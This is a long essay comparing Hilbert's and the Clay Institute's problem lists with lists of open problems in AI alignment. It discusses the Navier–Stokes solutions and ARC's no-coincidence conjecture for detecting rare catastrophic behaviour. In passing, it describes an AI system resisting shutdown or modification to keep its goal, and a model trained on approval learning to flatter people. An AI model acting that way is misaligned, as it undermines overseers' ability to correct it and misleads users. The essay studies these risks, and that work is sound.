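# How far mathematical problem lists can serve as a model for lists of open problems in AI alignment

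## The two kinds of list and why one was taken as a model for the other

A problem list is a published set of open problems meant to direct other people's research. The two most famous are in mathematics. The German mathematician David Hilbert published 23 problems in 1900, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, announced the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, and of being able to tell whether they do. Researchers in that field have written their own lists since about 2011, and modeled some of them on the mathematical ones. Whether that model fits matters to anyone who writes an alignment list, funds work on it or judges the results.

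### Hilbert's lecture and the Clay prizes

Hilbert presented 10 problems in a lecture at the second International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris on 8 August 1900, and the version he published afterwards had 23. The list's importance was not obvious at the time. According to the Simons Foundation's *Hilbert’s 23 Problems at ICM 2026* (2026), the organisers had expected about 1,000 people and 250 came, and Charlotte Angas Scott, who wrote up the meeting for an American journal, found the discussion after the lecture "desultory". The list gained its standing over the next few decades, partly because Hilbert, at 38, was already among the most respected mathematicians of his generation and taught at Göttingen, then the leading mathematics department in the world. Mathematicians who solved one of the problems joined what Hilbert's student Hermann Weyl called the "honors class".

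Before listing his problems in *Mathematical Problems*, Hilbert (1900) described what makes a problem worth posing. It should be clear and easy to grasp, and hard enough to tempt people without being out of reach. It should also be possible to show that a solution is correct in a finite number of steps, starting from hypotheses that are "exactly formulated". But he thought that judging a problem's value in advance was "difficult and often impossible", because the value depends on what science gains from the problem. His example was Fermat's claim that the equation xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The claim looks unimportant, but Ernst Kummer's attempts to prove it led to the theory of ideal numbers, which was central to number theory by 1900, when the claim was still unproved.

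Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's claim in the 1990s, was one of the four mathematicians and physicists on the board that chose the Clay problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute announced them at the Collège de France in Paris on 24 May 2000, offering $1 million for each of the seven, with no time limit. The list's purpose differed from Hilbert's. The institute's *The Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the board wanted to record some of the hardest questions mathematicians were already struggling with, rather than define new challenges. It also wanted to recognise achievement of historic size and show the public that mathematics still has a frontier. Jaffe, then the institute's president, recalls that either a proof or a counterexample would earn the money.

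| Problem | What it asks | State in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | Is every closed three-dimensional space in which any loop can shrink to a point equivalent to a sphere? | Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002–2003 |
| Riemann hypothesis | Do all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread, lie on one line? | Levent Alpöge proved it with the AI model Claude in November 2026 |
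| Navier–Stokes equations | Do the equations of fluid flow in three dimensions always have smooth solutions? | OpenAI published a proof in September 2026 that they can break down under a smooth outside force |
| Yang–Mills and the mass gap | Can one construct a certain kind of quantum theory rigorously, and show that its lightest particle has a positive mass? | A construction exists; the mass gap is open |
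| P versus NP | If a computer can check an answer quickly, can it also find one quickly? | Open |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Does a function attached to an elliptic curve, a type of cubic equation, reveal how rich its set of rational solutions is? | Open |
| Hodge conjecture | Do certain features of shapes given by polynomial equations always come from smaller shapes of the same kind? | Open |

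The Clay Mathematics Institute's count of solved problems lags behind the mathematics. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* has one column for each problem's mathematical status and another for its status with the institute, where only the Poincaré conjecture is listed as solved.

### What alignment is and what its lists look like

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. It does this using a very large set of numbers, its weights, rather than rules written by programmers. Training sets these weights. When the model makes a mistake on an example, an algorithm adjusts them so that it does better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train models in stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. Post-training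 then refines it, commonly by rewarding it for the kind of answer that human raters prefer. An AI system combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat window and web access.

Developers choose the training examples and rewards but don't directly control the behaviour that results. The reward is a measurable proxy for what they want. Bengio and colleagues distinguish two ways this can go wrong. First, the objective may be a poor proxy for the developer's goal. For example, a model rewarded for answers that people like may learn to flatter them. Second, the model may learn a goal that fits the training data but generalises badly to new situations.

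Inspection after the fact does not settle the matter either. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that developers train and test these systems on specific cases, which gives them limited information about how the systems behave on others, and that a short code patch cannot make the systems error-free.

An alignment list is a list of difficulties of this sort. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), which adapts an earlier list by the researcher known as davidad, has typical wording. Its first entry is "Value is fragile and hard to specify", with the explanation that small errors in specifying human values could have catastrophic results. Its second is "Corrigibility is anti-natural". An AI system that pursues a goal has reason to resist shutdown or modification, which would interfere with the goal. Each title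 describes an obstacle rather than a yes-or-no question. Research groups attach their work to these obstacles, with 24 research agendas attached to the first and 6 to the second.

Several other lists matter for the comparison:

- *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper of 2016, posed five practical problems about accidents in machine-learning systems.
- *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* covers four areas, which Hendrycks (2023) names in a summary as robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety.
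- Manyika, in *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, which dates from 2023 in its current form, has ten entries about AI and society at large. Alignment comes under the third.
- Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, in *Foundational challenges in assuring alignment and safety of large language models*, set out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions for the kind of model behind today's chatbots.
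- Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, led the writing of a list with more than 100 contributors and four broad areas.

Compared with a list of seven conjectures, the alignment lists read more like surveys of a field. They go from areas to research directions to questions, and a researcher could work on one entry for years without anyone expecting it to be finished.

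### How the model was borrowed

Much of the early discussion of alignment took place on LessWrong, a web forum. Luke Muehlhauser, who had joined the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) as an intern in April 2011, posted a short piece there on 5 July. *Open Problems* (Muehlhauser, 2011) opens with several precedents. Henri Poincaré described three unsolved problems in physics, and the young Einstein read about them and solved all three in 1905. Hilbert published 23 problems, and mathematicians solved about half of them in the following century. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used a blog to invite people to solve a problem together, which they "probably" did in seven weeks, and the resulting papers appeared under the joint pseudonym D.H.J. Polymath. The other precedents were the Clay institute's problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and a list of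 14 open problems in artificial life.

Muehlhauser then turned to Friendly AI, the term then used for advanced AI that is good for humanity. He wrote that even people able to work on it often had no clear picture of the open problems. He wanted someone to define each problem "with some precision", explain how the problems interact, point to existing research and suggest directions. A public definition would bring a problem to the attention of capable people, and a reward might draw them away from other work.

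The precedents had different purposes. Hilbert set an agenda, the Clay board offered prizes for old questions, and Gowers organised a collaboration. Poincaré's problems came from physics rather than mathematics: ultraviolet light knocking electrons out of metal, pollen grains jittering in water, and the failure to detect the earth's motion through the ether. Muehlhauser hoped for a clearer view of the field and more people in it, which is closest to Hilbert's purpose, though the idea of a reward comes from Clay. The standard of "some precision" is also well below what a million-dollar prize requires.

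Within a year, Muehlhauser proposed a higher standard. His *Proposal for Open Problems in Friendly AI* (June 2012) suggested a full document that would define the problems "as formally and precisely as possible", though he expected some to be easier to formalise than others. His model this time was a paper by Marcus Hutter on open problems in universal induction, a mathematical theory of prediction. One reader complained that the implied comparison with Poincaré and Hilbert gave "a bad arrogance vibe". Another was uncomfortable with Muehlhauser's view that much of the technical agenda should stay secret because it could be dangerous.

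Mathematics was a natural choice because people at the institute saw the main work of Friendly AI as turning philosophical questions about reasoning and decision-making into mathematical ones, and then solving those. They conceded that most of the problems were still at the philosophical stage. A list in the mathematical style therefore described the form they hoped to give the problems, and they expected writing it to help them do so.

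There was also a social reason. *The most important unsolved problems in ethics* (October 2012) lamented that moral philosophy had nothing like Hilbert's list, which had made work on any of its problems count as respectable mathematics and from which new graduate students could have learned what was worth a thesis. In *Open Problems Create Paradigms* (2020), John Wentworth explained how open problems can have this effect. A good open problem comes with a definition of what is wanted and an explanation of why it matters and why it is hard. It gives newcomers a place to start and confers status on whoever solves it. That status depends on everyone knowing that the problem is important and difficult, and on their being able to recognise a solution. Wentworth had doubts about the last condition. He thought that 50 researchers asked whether some proposal solved a problem about embedded agency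 (how to describe an agent that is itself part of the world it reasons about) would probably not agree.

Lists of open problems still became common in AI alignment. Posts under LessWrong's *Open Problems* tag include lists on subjects as narrow as a single research technique, such as Neel Nanda's series of 200 problems in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. LessWrong has a separate tag for problems in alignment theory that are "relatively crisply stated, unsolved, and considered important". Hilbert would have recognised all three conditions, though he might have wanted the problems stated more crisply.

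### Four claims about the difference

The case against the borrowing comes down to four claims:

1. A mathematical problem has a fixed statement, and an alignment problem does not.
2. Mathematicians can check a proposed solution, and alignment researchers cannot.
3. A mathematical problem does not expire, whereas an alignment problem can lose its point when AI systems change.
4. A mathematical problem has no deadline, whereas alignment researchers need their answers before people deploy the systems in question.

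Each claim needs testing from both sides, because it can fail by flattering mathematics or by underrating alignment research.

The Simons Foundation calls the wording of the Clay problems watertight but finds several of Hilbert's problems, at first glance, too vague to be meaningful. Some alignment researchers are trying to state their problems with full exactness. In *The open problems of the AI alignment field and their cruxes* (2026), Gunnar Zarncke tried to reduce each of the field's open problems to a proposition that is either true or false, and wrote parts of the result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A reader who went through the code replied that one of the theorems was trivial, and Zarncke largely agreed. That theorem was exact but revealed little about the original worry.

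The claim about checking has better support. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) separate crisp tasks, which have a clear test of success that experts agree on, from fuzzy tasks, which have none. Their first example of a crisp task is proving a mathematical result. They argue that researchers cannot directly measure whether an advanced AI system is aligned, because nobody can safely put the system where it could do serious harm and wait to see what happens. Researchers instead measure proxies, such as honesty tests, and have to judge how much these reveal. But alignment research also contains crisp tasks, including proofs and the code for experiments, so the claim does not cover the whole field.

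Manyika openly accepts that the list can go out of date, and does not claim that it is "comprehensive, final, or fixed in time". But Hilbert also began his lecture by saying that every age discards some of the previous age's problems as profitless, and some alignment problems have lasted. Muehlhauser's readers were arguing in 2011 about how to specify human values for a machine, and the same problem comes first in the Shallow Review's 2025 list.

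It is easier to defend the claim that there is a deadline than to say when it falls. Bowkis and colleagues fear that an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead to the deployment of a misaligned system before anyone finds the error, which leaves little room for trial and error. But Bengio and colleagues think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly stall, continue or accelerate dramatically, so nobody can say how long researchers have. Mathematicians have recently come under time pressure too. In a passage that Willison (2026) reposted in September, Terence Tao warned that AI is mining the stock of good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion", and that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI-powered effort to finish it first.

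## How exact the statements on mathematical lists are

Only some of Hilbert's 23 problems have exact statements. The 3rd, for example, is whether one can always cut a solid with flat faces into finitely many flat-faced pieces and reassemble them into any other such solid of the same volume. Hilbert's student Max Dehn showed in 1900, before the full list was in print, that the answer is no. He found a quantity, computed from the lengths of a solid's edges and the angles at which its faces meet, that cutting and reassembling cannot change. It is zero for a cube but not for a regular tetrahedron (a pyramid with four equilateral triangular faces), so one cannot turn a cube into a regular tetrahedron this way.

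The 10th problem is nearly as clear. Hilbert wanted a procedure that would decide, for any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has whole-number solutions, and Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that none exists. The 8th problem contains the Riemann hypothesis, which is either true or false, but Hilbert put other questions about prime numbers under the same heading, such as whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Alpöge's proof of November 2026 therefore settled the most famous part of the 8th problem and left the rest open.

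No theorem could finish Hilbert's 23rd problem, because its goal is the "further development of the methods of the calculus of variations". The calculus of variations is the study of which curves or surfaces make some quantity as small or as large as possible. His 4th problem is about geometries in which straight lines are still the shortest paths but other rules of Euclid fail. Mathematicians have solved it under some readings but have not agreed on how to read it.

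Mathematicians also sometimes accept a result but disagree about whether it answers the problem. In his second problem, Hilbert asked for a proof that the axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that the standard axioms cannot establish their own consistency, and Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that they are consistent, assuming a further principle from outside them. *Hilbert's first and second problems and the foundations of mathematics* treats Gödel's theorem as a negative solution. Other mathematicians doubt that it adequately resolves the problem.

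The Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (2026), a status review that predates the Riemann proof, has five labels for the 23 problems:

| Status in the 2026 review | Problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 3, 7, 10, 14, 17, 18, 21 | 7 |
| Resolved for some cases | 5, 6, 11, 13, 22 | 5 |
| It's complicated | 1, 2, 9, 15, 19, 20, 23 | 7 |
| Unresolved | 8, 12, 16 | 3 |
| Too vague | 4 | 1 |

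Other reviewers would draw up a different table. The Simons Foundation's *Hilbert's Problems*, an earlier review from 2020, marks ten problems as "unresolved" and leaves the other thirteen unmarked. The 11th problem has since been reclassified from unresolved to resolved for some cases, based on work Helmut Hasse did in the 1920s. The 1st went from unmarked to "complicated". Scientific American's *Hilbert Walked so the Clay Mathematics Institute Could Run* compared several books and websites and found that no two quite agreed about which problems were solved.

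A problem can be listed as resolved even though its statement is ambiguous. Hilbert's 21st problem is whether a system of linear differential equations always exists with given singular points and given behaviour around them. Josip Plemelj published a solution in 1908 that was accepted for some eighty years, until Andrei Bolibrukh found a counterexample. Such a system always exists under a looser definition of the class of equations, but not under a stricter one.

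### Questions that later mathematicians rewrote

The continuum hypothesis, Hilbert's 1st problem, looks like a yes-or-no question. Georg Cantor had shown that there are more real numbers (the points on a line) than whole numbers, though both sets are infinite. The hypothesis is that no set has a size in between. Set theorists write ℵ₀ for the size of the set of whole numbers and ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on for the next sizes up. In this notation, the hypothesis is that there are exactly ℵ₁ real numbers.

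Proofs usually start from a standard list of axioms about sets, known as ZFC. In 1938 Gödel described a restricted universe of sets in which all these axioms hold and the continuum hypothesis is true, so ZFC cannot refute it. In 1963 Paul Cohen invented a method called forcing and used it to show that ZFC cannot prove the hypothesis either. Both results assume that the axioms are free of contradiction, as *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) explains.

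Many set theorists have kept working on the problem, although that result could count as the answer. Gödel believed that the hypothesis was false and looked for additional axioms that would disprove it. *We must know -- We shall know* (2020) describes some results of the search. Matthew Foreman, Menachem Magidor and Saharon Shelah, and also Hugh Woodin, added principles that imply there are ℵ₂ real numbers, which would put exactly one size between the whole numbers and the reals. William Reinhardt derived a vastly larger number from a different principle. David Asperó and Ralf Schindler's lecture for the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, "Hilbert's first problem, revisited", is part of the same search.

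Shelah has also tried changing the question instead of the axioms. In *The Generalized Continuum Hypothesis revisited* he argues that the work of Gödel and Cohen is a negative solution to the problem as posed, and that this justifies reinterpreting it. He redefines what it means to raise one infinite number to the power of another, and proves from the usual axioms that a version of the hypothesis then holds almost always. He writes that a reader who has followed the argument to this point is "trapped into admitting" that he has solved Hilbert's first problem positively.

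Shelah has precedents for this. He quotes Andrew Gleason, who did much to solve Hilbert's 5th problem, as saying that the problem now known by that number is not the one Hilbert stated. Hilbert had asked about continuous groups of transformations and how they act on a space. Mathematicians found very early that what he hoped for was false for the action, so they kept the part about the group itself, which turned out to be true.

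Hilbert's question about the continuum hypothesis was worded exactly, but its answer depends on which axioms one may use, and in 1900 nobody had yet written down standard axioms for set theory.

Hilbert's 6th problem was vague from the start. He asked for a mathematical treatment of the axioms of physics before relativity and quantum theory existed, and the whole problem will probably never be finished. But he had two branches particularly in mind, probability and the mechanics of fluids, and later mathematicians could work on those. Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability its axioms in the early 1930s. For fluids, Hilbert wanted a rigorous passage from the motion of atoms to the equations for a continuous substance. Mathematicians split this into two steps, each involving a limit. The first is to start with Newton's laws for many colliding particles and show that, as the number of particles grows,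 their statistics follow Ludwig Boltzmann's equation. The second is to derive the equations of fluid flow from Boltzmann's equation. Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma completed the derivation in 2025.

Their theorem is exact, but whether it solves the 6th problem depends on how one interprets the problem. The 2020 review lists the problem as unresolved because physics has no "theory of everything", which no theorem about classical particles could supply. The 2026 review lists it as resolved for some cases. For both the 5th and 6th problems, someone eventually proved an exact statement that Hilbert had not written.

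### The four statements about Navier–Stokes

The Clay Mathematics Institute had experts do the sharpening in advance. Each prize problem has an official description, and under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *millennium prize rules* a solution must answer the questions in that description. Charles Fefferman wrote the one for the Navier–Stokes problem in 2000, and the institute now publishes it as *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (Fefferman, 2022). It concerns these equations:

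∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f, with div u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is an outside force such as gravity. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The condition div u = 0 means the fluid does not compress. A solution counts as physically reasonable only if velocity and pressure stay smooth for all time, with no jumps or infinite values, and the total energy stays bounded. In a second version of the problem, the flow repeats in every direction. This avoids difficulties at infinity, and the bound on energy is not needed.

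Fefferman asked for a proof of any one of four statements:

| Statement | Space | Outside force | What the solver must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unbounded | None | Every permitted starting flow has a physically reasonable solution |
| B | Repeating | None | The same as A |
| C | Unbounded | Any permitted smooth force | For some starting flow and some force, there is no physically reasonable solution |
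| D | Repeating | Any permitted smooth force | The same as C |

A and C could both have been true, although they look like opposites. A is false only if some flow breaks down with no force acting on it, while C also allows a breakdown under a force. Two people could therefore have proved one statement each, and both would have satisfied the official wording. Fefferman offered the choice of statements to give solvers "reasonable leeway" while keeping the heart of the problem. The text also needed errata, one of which makes explicit that in the repeating version the pressure has to repeat as well as the flow.

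The freedom to choose a force helps the solver a great deal, because almost any flow solves the equations if whatever fails to balance is counted as the force. It is hard, though, to find a flow whose speed becomes infinite while that force stays smooth. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years on a way of doing this. Tao (2026) sketches it in general form in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. The equation can be written as N(u) = f, where N(u) stands for everything in it except the force f. Suppose that a flow u₁ already solves it with a force f₁. The next step is to add a correction v that varies over much shorter distances, chosen so that N(u₁ + v) − N(u₁) is close to zero. This changes the flow a lot and the force hardly at all. If the step is repeated at finer and finer scales, the flow can blow up in the limit while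 the force remains well behaved.

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had constructed a blowup, but their forces were too rough for the Clay problem. On 7 September 2026 Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with extensive help from AI models, announced a version with smooth forces for three simpler equations, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI published its result for Navier–Stokes the next day. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks. The terms in the equations grow without limit but nearly cancel, leaving a smooth force. This proves C, and OpenAI also proved D.

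This was a solution by the official wording. Fefferman said he was "thrilled that the problem was solved", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says more cautiously that the problem has "apparently been settled" and that the evaluation will be unhurried.

Many specialists were less satisfied. "The most important problem is unsolved," Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* Most research groups had been looking for a flow that breaks down without an outside force. Córdoba answered that all known fluids are under some outside force, so it makes sense to include one. That is a fair defence of including a force, but a weaker defence of this particular one, which is highly contrived and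 resembles nothing in nature. On 17 September three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force.

Howlett calls statement C a loophole that the AI model found and exploited. I think that description is a little unfair to the model and to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

Statement C had been in the official text since 2000, and the two mathematicians had chosen the forced route before any AI system tried it. OpenAI had also set separate groups of agents to work on A and B. But when proving any one of four statements counts as a solution, a solver with enough resources can try all four and stop at the first one it proves, which may not be the one the experts cared about.

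The specialists got their answer ten weeks later. Tao (2026) reported on 20 November, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, that Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved that Navier–Stokes flows can blow up with no outside force. The proof again made heavy use of AI and has a version that a computer can check. It took a different route, in which they first numerically built an approximate solution that reproduces its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, and then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Zero is a smooth force, so this breakdown also fits the wording of C or D. If the November proof had come first, it would have answered both the prize question and the specialists' question, and few people would have noticed that the two were different.

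Even the question without a force may not be the most important one about these equations. *Navier--Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026) describes three possibilities: flows stay smooth forever; they break down but their later course is still uniquely determined; or they break down and can then continue in more than one way. The Clay problem separates the first possibility from the other two. The mathematician Olga Ladyzhenskaya emphasized uniqueness, which separates the third from the first two. A proof of breakdown would rule out the first possibility but would not by itself settle whether a flow's later course is uniquely determined.

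Fefferman's wording was exact enough for a prize, because it let people establish within days which statement OpenAI had proved. The argument that followed was about the statement's importance, which exact wording could not settle. Tao had written in September that solving such problems is "only a proxy goal" for mathematical understanding, and a proxy can be exact and still miss some of what people wanted from it.

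### Why Hilbert could afford to be vague

The historian Jeremy Gray told the Simons Foundation that if he were "Hilbert's lawyer", he would argue that Hilbert's looser problems are "vague for a purpose". An open-ended problem leaves mathematicians room to interpret it and to keep working after someone has answered one version.

People who pose an unsolved problem don't yet know whether it is the right question, and Scientific American suggests that the most important effect of Hilbert's messier problems was sometimes to make mathematicians work out what the right questions were. Hilbert's statement of the 12th problem, on extending a theorem about certain number systems, contained mistakes that probably delayed progress, but work on the problem led to class field theory, now a branch of algebraic number theory. Hilbert made the 23rd problem vague on purpose. He remarked that he had so far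 kept to problems as definite as possible, because those attract people most, but that he would close with a general one because he thought the calculus of variations was undervalued. The field made rapid progress in the following decades.

It is hard to know how much the vagueness of Hilbert's 23rd problem helped the calculus of variations, because the field was already advancing in 1900 and we can't observe how it would have developed without his list. Exact problems also led to further work. The 10th has a precise statement and a definite answer, and mathematicians still study related questions about narrower classes of equations. Hilbert's remark about the 23rd suggests that he saw a general problem as an exception that needed a reason.

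Two conditions limited the harm done by vagueness. One is that mathematicians share a standard of proof. Hilbert's 13th problem is whether the solutions of seventh-degree equations can be built out of functions of only two variables. In 1957 Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved that this is possible if the functions need only be continuous. Some mathematicians now think that Hilbert had algebraic functions in mind, for which the question is open. They can argue about his intention without casting doubt on the 1957 theorem. Once someone has chosen an exact version of a vague problem, everyone can agree on whether a proof settles that version.

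An alignment entry such as "Value is fragile and hard to specify" lacks that protection. Two researchers may read it differently, and even if they agree on a reading, they may disagree about whether a proposal meets it, which was Wentworth's worry about embedded agency. Gray's defence therefore applies best to entries that researchers can make precise enough to check, even if they do so in several incompatible ways.

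The other condition is time. The theorem of Deng, Hani and Ma came 125 years after Hilbert's lecture, and it took about eighty years for anyone to discover that Plemelj's answer to the 21st problem held only on the looser reading. Neither delay put anyone in danger. If developers rely on a supposed solution to an alignment problem when they deploy a system, a misreading of the problem could cause harm long before anyone finds a counterexample.

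## Turning an alignment worry into an exact statement

One way to prevent misreadings is to fix a problem's exact wording in advance, as Fefferman did for the Navier–Stokes problem. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, have tried this with the basic worry that an AI model may behave well on every input its developers try, but disastrously on some rare input that they don't.

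Testing is a poor defence against rare catastrophes. If one input in a billion triggers the disaster, a model will pass a million random tests 99.9% of the time. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a plan to work from the model's weights instead. ARC's researchers hope to estimate from a network's internal structure how often it would cause a catastrophe, then train it until that estimate is acceptably small. Nobody would need to see the model misbehave first. The plan can only work if surprising behaviour always has an explanation in the network's structure.

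### From the worry to the conjecture

That assumption has a counterpart in mathematics. Gowers asked why mathematicians believe things they can't prove, for example that every digit turns up equally often in the decimal expansion of π. He answered that it would be an outrageous coincidence if 3 made up 11% of the digits instead of 10%, and that such coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. The reason may be a proof or just an informal argument that makes the pattern unsurprising.

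Some of the researchers the Alignment Research Center (ARC) talked to shared this intuition and others didn't, and the principle was so loose that the disagreement was hard to settle. In 2023, ARC's researchers therefore wrote a version precise enough to be true or false. Eric Neyman published it in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), along with some versions they had discarded.

The researchers first replaced the neural network with something simpler. They started with graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines, and the coincidence was that a graph had far more triangles than chance would produce. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, one of them recalls that this version turned out to be true, but for a fairly uninteresting reason.

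They moved on to circuits, which are fixed arrangements of simple gates that turn one string of 0s and 1s into another. They first tried circuits with a single output bit, where the coincidence was that the output is 1 on every input. But some natural kinds of random circuit nearly always compute a constant, so there would be nothing surprising to explain. A checker could also ignore any explanation and just run the circuit on a few random inputs. Next they tried circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, where the coincidence was that the output is never all zeros. Sampling was no longer enough, because an all-zeros output could be too rare to find, but random circuits still didn't behave like random functions.

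The version they kept uses reversible circuits. Every gate in such a circuit can run backwards, so no two inputs give the same output, and random circuits of this kind do seem to scramble their inputs thoroughly. Each circuit C maps 3n bits to 3n bits. Property P(C) holds if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

To see how unlikely this is, take n = 10. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles like a random shuffle, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that ends in ten zeros. The chance that none of them does is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, a decimal that begins with more than 400 zeros. Some circuits have the property anyway. One example is the circuit that flips every bit. Its simple structure explains the property, because flipping every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

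The conjecture is that there is always some such structure and that a short message can point it out. Stated exactly, there is an algorithm V, the verifier, which takes a reversible circuit C and a string of bits π, the advice string. V runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. It meets two conditions:

- Whenever a circuit C has the property P(C), some advice string π makes V accept, that is, output 1. The length of π grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of C.
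- If someone draws C at random, there is a 99% chance that no such advice string makes V accept it.

Neyman also specifies how to draw a random circuit. The circuit has n² layers of n gates, with random wiring, and each gate is chosen at random from the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. These details matter because, as one reader pointed out, if every gate were a Toffoli gate, a standard reversible gate, an input of all zeros would always produce an output of all zeros. No circuit would then have the property, so the conjecture would be trivially true.

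### What the exact version leaves out

| In the original worry | In the conjecture | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| A network trained on data about the world | A reversible circuit | Training, and everything the network learned from it |
| A disastrous act | An output ending in n zeros | Any judgement about what is disastrous |
| Inputs that people might really send | Every input ending in n zeros | How likely each input is |
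| Disaster is rare enough to accept | There is no bad input at all | Degrees of risk |
| Good grounds for trusting the network | An advice string that V accepts | A guarantee that there is no bad input |

The loss in the last row is easy to miss. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. By the same kind of estimate, it has about a 37% chance of having no bad input. V has to accept every circuit with no bad input, so the unchanged bits ought to be enough for V to accept, and V will then also accept similar circuits that do have one. When V accepts, it has found something unusual that could explain an absence of bad inputs, but it hasn't proved that there are none.

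ARC's researchers deliberately weakened the conjecture. If V had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, rather than 99% of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. A single bad input is a short proof that a circuit lacks the property, and NP = coNP would mean that there is also a short proof whenever a circuit has it. Most complexity theorists and ARC's own researchers think NP = coNP is false. A worried developer would like a short proof that no bad input exists, but ARC had to give that up to get a conjecture its researchers could believe.

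### A version for neural networks

Scott Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment*, based on a talk from October 2025, describes a version closer to the original worry. He attributes this version to Paul Christiano, who founded ARC. A neural network turns 2n bits into n numbers, and an output in which every number is negative represents the disaster. You are given the network's weights, and either they are random or the network never produces an all-negative output. Christiano thinks a short message could convince you, with 99% confidence, that the second case holds. Aaronson is sceptical, and suspects that a network that avoids the bad output would usually do so for some inscrutable reason.

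The question only makes sense if random networks behave like random functions, and many don't. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out which ones do. They fed two different inputs into a very wide random network and followed the correlation between the results from layer to layer. It depends on the activation function σ, the function that each neuron applies to its total input. If the correlation is zero at one layer, then at the next layer it is

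(mean of σ)² / (mean of σ²)

where both means are over a standard normal distribution. A common choice of σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For ReLU the formula gives 1/π, so two unrelated signals have a correlation of about 0.32 one layer later. The correlation then climbs towards 1, and a deep random ReLU network gives almost the same answer to everything. If σ has mean zero, as the S-shaped function tanh does, the correlation dies away exponentially with depth. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU has the same effect.

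Dunbar and Aaronson then stated a conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs, n neurons per layer, random Gaussian weights and a depth proportional to log n. The property is that no input of 1s and −1s gives an all-negative output. The verifier must meet the same two conditions as before.

The printed wording seems to contain an error. Each of the 2ⁿ such inputs has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an all-negative output, so a random network has on average one input that does. By ARC's kind of estimate, about 37% of random networks would have none. The verifier would have to accept all of these and still reject 99% of random networks, which is impossible. Using twice as many input bits as output numbers, as the version in Aaronson's talk does, easily fixes this by making the property extremely rare. Neyman allowed for such an error when he wrote that ARC would want to know if its conjecture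 is false, assuming that its researchers had not "messed up the conjecture statement".

### What a proof would and would not show

Apart from that slip, neither version appears to have been proved or disproved by early December 2026. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether theirs is true. ARC's researchers found that small circuits with the property have very obvious structure, which is mild evidence for the original version. However, one of them reports that many theoretical computer scientists think the original is false. A follow-up post from March 2025, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, shows that the conjecture and a plausible extra assumption together imply much stronger versions of the conjecture.

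An exact statement makes a solution easier to check but not easier to find, and this conjecture may never be settled. Neyman thinks that if it is true, it is probably independent of ZFC, like the continuum hypothesis, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by pure chance. Disproving it would also prove that P ≠ NP, and so solve one of the Clay problems, as long as the property is as rare as researchers expect. This is because if P = NP, a computer could quickly decide whether any given circuit has the property, and the conjecture would be true without any need for advice.

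A proof would show that short explanations exist for an unlikely property of circuits, but not how to find them. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano judges separately whether explanations exist and how hard they are to find. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, and a proof would support that view. It would not affect his other estimate, which gives less than even odds that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network.

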